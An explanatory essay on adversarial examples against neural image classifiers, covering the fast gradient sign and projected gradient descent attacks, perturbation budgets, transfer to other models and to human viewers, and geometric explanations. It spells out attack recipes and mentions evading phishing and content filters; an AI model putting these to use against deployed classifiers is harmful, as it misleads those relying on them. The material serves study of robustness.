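# Why small input changes fool neural classifiers but rarely people, and what human oversight can catch

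## What small perturbations do to a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs, altered so slightly that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference, or none that matters, yet the model's answer changes from one animal to another. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks for image recognition have this weakness. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers on it at more than 3,000. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved.

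### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. In a programming tutorial, Anish Athalye attacks a classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each input is 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers.

The classifier passes the list of numbers through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear operations to produce one raw score for each label in a fixed set (1,000 labels in Athalye's case). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the total of the exponentiated scores, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. People usually call that probability the classifier's confidence, but it need not match how often the answer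 is right.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use the common one, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives "panda" 57.7% on a picture of a panda has a loss of 0.55; at 1% the loss would be 4.6, and at 100% it would be zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the coefficients in its multiplications. To find which way to adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently, in one backward pass through the network.

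The same pass can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed, which gives an attacker nearly all the information needed to work out how to change the image.

### Finding the perturbation

The attacker wants the loss to rise but may change each pixel value by at most some small amount, epsilon (ε). Close to the original image the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function. If the slope for pixel value number i is gᵢ, then changing that value by ηᵢ adds about gᵢηᵢ to the loss, and the total change is the sum of all such terms. Each term reaches its maximum when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

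x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ lists the slope of the loss for each pixel value; "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. Suppose three pixel values have slopes of +0.5, −0.02 and +0.0001, and ε is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The method raises the first value by 8, lowers the second by 8 and raises the third by 8. It ignores how steep the slopes are because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how much another can change. Hundreds of thousands of these small changes, all raising the loss, can together change the label the classifier assigns.

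The straight-line approximation fails further from the starting image, so one long step can fail to fool the classifier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the single-step method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Kurakin and his co-authors took many short steps instead. Their procedure moves every pixel value by 1, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and moves again. After each step, it clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255, setting it to the nearest permitted value. For ε = 16, this takes 20 steps.

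Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on the Inception v3 network, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The single-step method halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 out of 255. Larger budgets added little until about 32, and by 128 the pictures were unrecognisable to people too. Repeated short steps produced finer patterns that left the picture intact and, at small budgets, caused more errors. In later experiments, the researchers kept to budgets of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Projected gradient descent is similar to the repeated-step method but starts from random points within the permitted range. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

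### Budgets and targets

The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of the change, and it depends on how size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench, the most widely used benchmark in the field according to *VanillaBench* (2026), tests models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images of 3,072 numbers each. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget, however, lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without the norm and the size of the budget.

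Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "cat". In a targeted attack, the classifier must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "dog". The formula above is for untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted form, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), which replaces the correct label with the target t and the plus sign with a minus, so that the loss for the target falls.

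The type of attack affects how easily a person checking the output can catch the error. Kurakin and his co-authors found that untargeted attacks on ImageNet could produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, which turns a dog into an aeroplane. Anybody would notice that mistake, but many people would miss the wrong breed of sled dog.

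### The discovery

Spammers had reason to fool classifiers long before anyone tried it on photographs. NIST (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples for simple spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently began using gradients to find adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group gave the phenomenon its name.

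In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the plausible assumption that a network that recognises objects well should ignore changes too small to affect what a picture shows. They picked an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network give that label. The exact problem is hard, so they used an optimiser that traded the size of the change against the loss for the chosen label. It worked on every image and every network they tried. They published randomly chosen pictures altered so that AlexNet, then a leading network, classified them all as "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under two steps out of 255.

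Szegedy and colleagues then fed the altered images to other networks. A perturbation transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. In a test on handwritten digits, perturbations that made their target network misclassify every image caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape, but only 5.9% in one trained on entirely different images. Random noise of about the same size caused 2% to 3% errors, so at this strength the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks with no training images in common. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a typical change of 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%. Transfer lets an attacker who cannot see inside a model build a substitute, find perturbations that fool it, and use them against the original.

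A year later, Goodfellow and his co-authors published the picture that made the subject famous. They started with a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a fast-gradient-sign perturbation with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The attack was untargeted, so they had not chosen "gibbon" in advance. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone, which looks like a speckle of coloured dots when magnified, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

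The panda is weaker evidence about human eyesight than it seems, because the two published images are identical. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit image in the figure. The network's weakness doesn't depend on such precision, though. Kurakin and his co-authors printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without controlling the light or angle. The network still mislabelled a large fraction of them.

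### Noise, blur and two kinds of accuracy

Adversarial perturbations fool a classifier because of their direction, which random noise almost never matches. Szegedy and his co-authors covered handwritten digits with random noise about sixteen times as strong as their adversarial perturbations, until the digits were hardly readable, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. It labelled none of the adversarial versions correctly, though they looked almost untouched. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise that shifted each pixel up or down by the full ε, the same size of change an attacker would use. It still mislabelled 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign examples, against 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

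Blur and other ordinary corruptions are usually visible, and no one chooses them with a particular network in mind. Researchers therefore measure a model's average accuracy across many kinds of corruption at several strengths. For adversarial perturbations, they measure the worst case. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image counts as an error if even one of billions of permitted changes produces a wrong label.

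Nobody can try every permitted change, and computing a model's exact robust accuracy is intractable in general. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images the model still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. RobustBench runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, and NIST notes that the field has a history of stronger attacks defeating defences soon after publication.

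Croce and colleagues adopt perturbation budgets from earlier work, which are meant to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. The true label of a photograph is whatever people see in it, so the definition of a classifier's error assumes that people still see the same thing after the change.

### What "people are robust" can mean

That statement can mean at least three things: that people do not notice the change even with both versions in front of them, that they give the same label after seeing the picture for a fraction of a second, or that they give the same label when they have as much time as they want.

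People can often notice a change to an image and still recognize what it shows. Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked handwritten digits with changes of up to a quarter of the full range from black to white, which anyone can see, but the digits are still readable. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly distinguish changes that people cannot detect from changes that only preserve the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture crudely to get past an automated filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also mention that people short of time may be vulnerable to perturbation attacks themselves, in which case their robustness would depend on having time to reflect.

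Goodfellow argues that if brains made the same mistakes as networks, perturbations made for networks would transfer to people, and we would experience them as optical illusions, which we don't. This is a fair argument about someone studying a picture at leisure, but introspection could miss a weak effect on quick judgements. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) says that experiments comparing people with models generally find systematic differences under both limited and unlimited viewing time. These differences don't show that people are immune to the perturbations that fool models.

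People reviewing a classifier's labels can catch these errors by noticing that a label does not fit the picture. They normally have no original to compare with, so whether they can detect the perturbation itself hardly matters. They do have to see the case, judge the picture correctly in the time available, and know enough to see that the label is wrong. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed the inputs it marked as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. Reviewers who receive only uncertain inputs would not see a panda labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

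## How people respond to the same perturbations

Experimenters can't run backpropagation through a person's brain, so they can't compute the perturbation that would best fool a particular viewer. Instead, they use neural networks to compute perturbations and test Goodfellow's view that these don't transfer to people.

### A glance at an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make perturbations that would work on people. They made each one using ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another that wasn't used to make it. They put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur the picture increasingly towards its edges, much as the eye does when it looks at the centre. They also let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255.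 Viewers can see a change of that size on a screen, but with enough time they still recognise the object.

In each session, participants sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Each picture stayed on the screen for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. The researchers kept the exposures this short for two reasons. First, people with plenty of time get nearly every picture right, which hides any small loss of accuracy. After a glance, they make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a small perturbation can change more of their answers. Second, the networks in this experiment pass information in only one direction, from pixels to label, while the visual cortex also sends many signals from later stages back to earlier ones. Those return signals take time, so a short exposure should make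 human vision work more like the networks.

A visible perturbation could cause errors just by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength and texture, but its details no longer lined up with the picture's. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and the condition, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

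People also made slightly more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. That figure comes from the original experiment with 38 participants, which the 2023 paper republished alongside new experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence here. Most participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 individual comparisons, and in 61 of them the person did worse with the upright perturbation.

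Elsayed and colleagues added a condition with a slightly larger budget of 40, in which no answer could be right. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and show it to someone who could only answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted class more than half the time. Merely spoiling the picture should not favour dogs over cats, so this is better evidence than the error rates that people and classifiers share a sensitivity to these perturbations. The bias was clear in people's quick answers, but the researchers could not detect it in the slow ones.

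Veerabadran and colleagues tested directly whether time protects people by giving 50 new participants as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs, again at a budget of 32. The participants still made more errors on the adversarial images (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%). That gap is within the range found in the brief test, although it comes from different people and a single pair of classes. The researchers acknowledge that perturbations this large may hide some of the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The flipped perturbations in the control images don't rule this out, because they cover different details. Some of the well-known effect on "time-limited humans" may therefore have little to do with time or with any similarity between people and networks.

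### Two versions of one picture

For their new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues cut the budget to between 2 and 16 and dropped the time limit. Participants saw two differently perturbed versions of the same picture side by side, and the pair stayed on the screen until they answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants. Kurakin and colleagues' single-step attack had already halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest of these budgets, 2.

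In one experiment, people chose between two versions of a picture of something such as a cat. The researchers had perturbed one version to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. People picked the raised version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Sharpening could explain this, since a sharper cat looks more like a cat. Another experiment used pictures of something else, such as an omelette. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation mirrored from left to right. People picked the unmirrored version 5 to 7 points more often than chance. The unmirrored versions also looked more distorted, which might have influenced people's choices, but a separate control suggested that it didn't.

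In the most convincing design, people compared a version of an image perturbed towards "cat" with one perturbed towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the one that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. The bias was again 5 to 7 points. Neither sharpness nor distortion can explain it, because the pictures stayed the same while the answers changed with the question.

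All these figures average over the four budgets, and the bias grew with the budget. At a budget of 2, in the cat-or-truck design, people chose in the networks' direction on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If a viewer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest, half the guesses will agree with it by luck. Under that assumption, the perturbation would have to determine only 4 answers in every 100 to produce the 52% rate, compared with about 71 for the 85.3% rate.

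Even a much larger bias in this task would not mean that people saw the picture as something else. Suppose the visual system scores labels as a classifier does, and a picture of an omelette gets 10 for "omelette" and 1 for "cat". A perturbation raises the "cat" score to 1.1. Someone naming the picture compares 10 with 1.1 and still says "omelette". Someone choosing the more cat-like of two versions compares 1.1 with 1, and the "omelette" score doesn't matter because it is the same for both. A forced choice can therefore detect an influence far too weak to change a label. In a classifier, the same kind of perturbation raises the wrong label's score above the right one's. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even at a perturbation budget of 16.

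The networks' design also made some difference. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations made at a budget of 16 by convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, and by self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. People judged the self-attention versions more like the target class on roughly 60% to 63% of trials. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose whichever version had the stronger edges. So people seem to respond at least partly to real structure in perturbations that look like noise.

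In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023) takes the result as a reason to worry about AI-made material that manipulates people. A weak influence could matter if it reached millions of viewers. But the experiments used images of cats, trucks and bottles, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether the method could make, for example, a face look more trustworthy.

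### Guessing the machine's label

People can also see the original object correctly and still work out what a machine mistook it for. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this mainly with "fooling images", which are patterns that don't depict anything obvious but that a network labels confidently, such as a golden blob labeled "bagel". The researchers told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. They also tested handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with strange surface textures. Over eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants matched the machine more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify such images.

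Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure reflects how many people beat chance but not by how much. In one experiment, participants saw 48 pictures and picked from 48 labels each time, so someone guessing at random would match the machine about once. The original analysis counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Someone guessing at random has a 37% chance of exactly one match and a 26% chance of two or more, so the method would report about 45% agreement (26% plus half of 37%) even if every participant guessed.

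The same data look quite different as an average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label:

| What participants chose between | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: the machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: the machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
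| Eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: the nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement is still above chance in every row. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude cues such as colour to rule out labels. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. If the alternatives are random, "volcano" is an easy guess. The researchers replaced them with a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which could all share that orange curve, and chose competing alternatives for nine other images in the same way. People agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network had assigned its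 labels from 1,000 possibilities with more than 99% confidence.

The choice of images mattered just as much. With the same ten labels, people agreed with the network well above chance on one set of fooling images and below chance on another. On new static-like images that the researchers generated, agreement was at chance. The researchers also tested images that ten different networks labelled with high confidence. Two networks picked at random agreed on these more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network agreed about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive.

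The reply is more convincing about the size of the effect. Zhou and Firestone showed that many fooling images share visible features with the things machines mistake them for. But they thought it unlikely that people would have recognised most of the images without a list of labels, and they doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. They compared the resemblance to that of a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Someone checking a machine's output can't count on such resemblances to foresee its mistakes, especially without a short list of possible mistakes.

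### Changes that do alter what people report

The perturbations discussed so far came from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples made against them, paired with the correct labels. These networks resist small perturbations, so fooling them takes larger changes, which often look meaningful to people.

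The researchers showed 119 people perturbed pictures for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With the strongest perturbations in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The effect was much the same for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glance.

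The changes behind these results had a maximum L2 length of 30, measured over 150,528 numbers scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 20 steps out of 255 per number. On their project page, Gaziv and colleagues describe lengths of 3 or less as typical in studies of attacks on networks, which is at most about 2 steps per number. So the changes that altered people's answers were about ten times as large as those that usually fool an ordinary network. They were still small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, typically about 130, and random noise of length 30 hardly affects human recognition.

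Perturbations of the same size made on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Adversarial training had made the network sensitive to different image changes, and people were sensitive to some of these too. According to *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), image changes can also steer the activity of neurons in monkeys. Still, perturbations had to be about twice as strong to affect people as much as they affected a second, separately trained network of the same robust type.

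It is unclear whether these people were fooled. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled their participants because a person with unlimited time still saw the original animal. Here the perturbation may have added enough cat features to a dog picture that "cat" is a fair answer. *L-WISE* (2024), a later project that uses similar perturbations to help people learn image categories, suggests calling such added features "hallucinations", since they depict things that were never in front of the camera. If the true label is whatever people see, a picture that most of them call a cat is no longer simply a mislabelled dog. The experiment is then evidence that a small pixel distance does not guarantee unchanged content, but much weaker evidence that people make the panda-to-gibbon kind of mistake.

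Adversarial training does not necessarily make networks categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two adversarially trained networks favour different labels. These were new pictures rather than slightly altered photographs. Sixty people chose between the two labels without a time limit. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, while the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten viewers agreed.

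The method searched for each network's weak points, which partly explains the chance-level agreement for the four targets. Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, give a fairer idea of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Although Gaziv and colleagues found directions in which people and robust networks respond alike, the two evidently respond differently in many others.

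### What remains of human robustness

All of these experiments put the networks at a disadvantage, because an attacker can search a network directly for weak points but can only try on people what worked elsewhere. The fairest comparison is therefore with networks that the attacker also couldn't search. Even then, the perturbations affect people far less (52% against 85.3% in the cat-or-truck test). These results show how well perturbations transfer to people, but not whether each person has weak points of their own that no one knows how to find. Elsayed and colleagues raised the same doubt about unhurried viewers, who may be robust in general or only to perturbations made on one-directional networks.

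Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, have come closest to designing images that target individual people. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about ambiguous handwritten digits, tuned a separate model to each person's answers, and used pairs of these models to generate digits that two particular people would read differently. This worked better than a random baseline. But the digits are ambiguous, like a scrawl between a 3 and a 5, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to slight changes in clear pictures.

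Only the smallest perturbations are invisible to people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people viewed 50 pictures, half of them altered, and marked the ones they thought were altered, without the originals for comparison. They marked 42% of the altered pictures at a perturbation budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Visibility also depends on the attack method. In a second test, all the pictures were altered with a budget of 16, and people picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures made by one method and about 30% of those made by another.

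People who see a picture only briefly are mostly robust to these perturbations, but they make a few percentage points more errors at a budget of 32. The claim that people are robust is best supported when they have as much time as they want: they nearly always still identify the picture correctly if the perturbation was made on an ordinary network at the budgets of 16 or less that researchers commonly use. No experiment has shown that this extends to perturbations designed for the particular person looking, and it fails for the larger changes that can be made using adversarially trained networks.

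## Explanations from the geometry of high-dimensional inputs

An image made of 3,072 numbers is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a perturbation moves it a short distance. Distances and volumes behave counterintuitively in such a space. Some researchers think this geometry mainly explains why networks have adversarial examples. If they are right, the question is why such small changes seem to fool people so rarely.

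### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first explanation of this kind. It starts with a linear classifier, which chooses between two labels by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. The slopes of this score are simply the weights, so within a limit of ε per input the fast gradient sign method achieves the largest possible shift:

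ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.05, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one input by ε then shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.031, or about 0.0016. If all 3,072 shifts point the same way, the score moves by about 4.8. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the typical total is only 0.0016 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The aligned perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far, although both change every input by the same amount.

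With weights of equal size, this ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. For the classifier that Athalye attacked, which has 268,203 inputs, it would be about 518. In a two-label classifier, a score of 2.4 corresponds to 92% confidence. The aligned perturbation's shift of 4.8 would turn that into 92% confidence in the wrong label, while the random perturbation would barely change it.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small input changes, because their designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. As evidence, they pointed out that the fast gradient sign method also fools deep networks. Attacks that take repeated steps work even better. They would have no advantage against a truly linear classifier, so the curvature of a network's loss must matter too.

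Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument. The shift grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score that the attacker has to overcome, since it is a sum over the same inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of shift to score stays constant. They checked this with linear classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s, one at 28 by 28 pixels and one at 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with L2 lengths of 4.6 and 31, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

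They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so moving an image towards the other class turns its right half grey. People would also place such an image between the two classes.

Their own explanation is that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes have values of −1 and +1 in one direction, and both stay within 0.01 of zero in another. If a classifier used only the first value, every image would lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If it also added 50 times the second value to its score, the score would change by at most 0.5 on real images. That would cause no errors, but the boundary would now pass within about 0.02 of a typical image. The researchers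 call this boundary tilting, and a test of accuracy on unaltered images can't reveal it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the related point that the more dimensions the whole space has beyond those of the data, the more directions an attacker has for leaving the region where the data lie.

### Errors in random noise

Networks make more mistakes than people on pictures covered with random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that this weakness and adversarial examples are the same thing.

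Their calculation assumes that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the picture. Noise has thousands of components, but only the one that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. If each component has a standard deviation of σ, and a fraction μ of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance to the boundary must be

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, because its length combines all 3,072 components. A classifier that gets 99% of these noisy copies right therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original input than a typical noisy copy is.

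Ford and his co-authors tested the formula on real networks. For each picture, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On most pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found an error at roughly the distance the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The fit wasn't always close. On one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. When they allowed errors with any label, the search found one at 0.024.

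Another version of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how sets expand under bell-curve noise, implies that the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. This distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. The inequality applies to real photographs because the experimenters add the noise and know its distribution exactly. But it covers only small changes to pictures that are already noisy. For clean pictures, the argument still depends on the observation that network boundaries are fairly flat.

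This makes adversarial examples less mysterious, because a modest error rate in noise is enough to explain them, without any unusual behaviour in the network. It also means that explaining the difference between people and networks requires explaining why people cope better with noise.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task whose geometry they knew completely. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

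A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search still found errors, even when restricted to points on the same sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one puts the poles. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Even when packed around the north pole, an error region covering 1% of the surface must extend down to a height of about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, which brings it near most points on the sphere. Gilmer and his co-authors proved that packing the errors around a pole maximizes the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error. That maximum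 is roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and n the number of dimensions. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in ten million, raises it only from about 0.10 to 0.23.

The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, but a classifier for this task need not make any. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same network got most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong but still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the mistakes along different axes cancelled out on typical points. Ordinary training does little to correct mistakes that almost never affect an answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a different method can produce a robust classifier for the spheres, while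 copying the label of the nearest known point fails on the outer sphere. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person wouldn't need a million examples to notice that every point is at one of two distances from the centre.

The theorem also assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly, but images don't. Handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others. To see how much this matters, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier with about the same error rate could therefore be about five times as robust on these digits, and the geometry of the data can't account for the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which surveys the theory of deep learning, likewise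 concludes that such bounds probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

Part of the shortfall may come from how networks are built. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training. But a random network hasn't learned to recognise anything, so the proof shows only that small changes can flip its output.

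### Proofs that cover every classifier

The spheres theorem has nothing to say about a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even then. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a cube that has one dimension per value. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's images, where 1 would mean an even spread over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

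1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length 1 changes a typical value by less than 5 steps out of 255, so the result looks like a proof that nearly every image has an adversarial example.

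But U is 1 only for images like television static, in which every pixel varies independently over its full range. If pictures of cats used only 99% of the range of each of the 3,072 values, they would occupy 0.99^3072 of the cube, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. U would be at least 25 trillion, and the guarantee at ε = 1 would disappear. Real photographs occupy far less of the cube than that, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Shafahi and his co-authors acknowledge that highly concentrated classes can escape the theorem, and that its guarantees are particularly weak for L-infinity budgets, which researchers use most.

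If a small step changes a perfect classifier's answer, the correct label has changed as well, because the two classes are that close together. A person should change their answer too, so the theorem does not show that a perfect classifier can be fooled.

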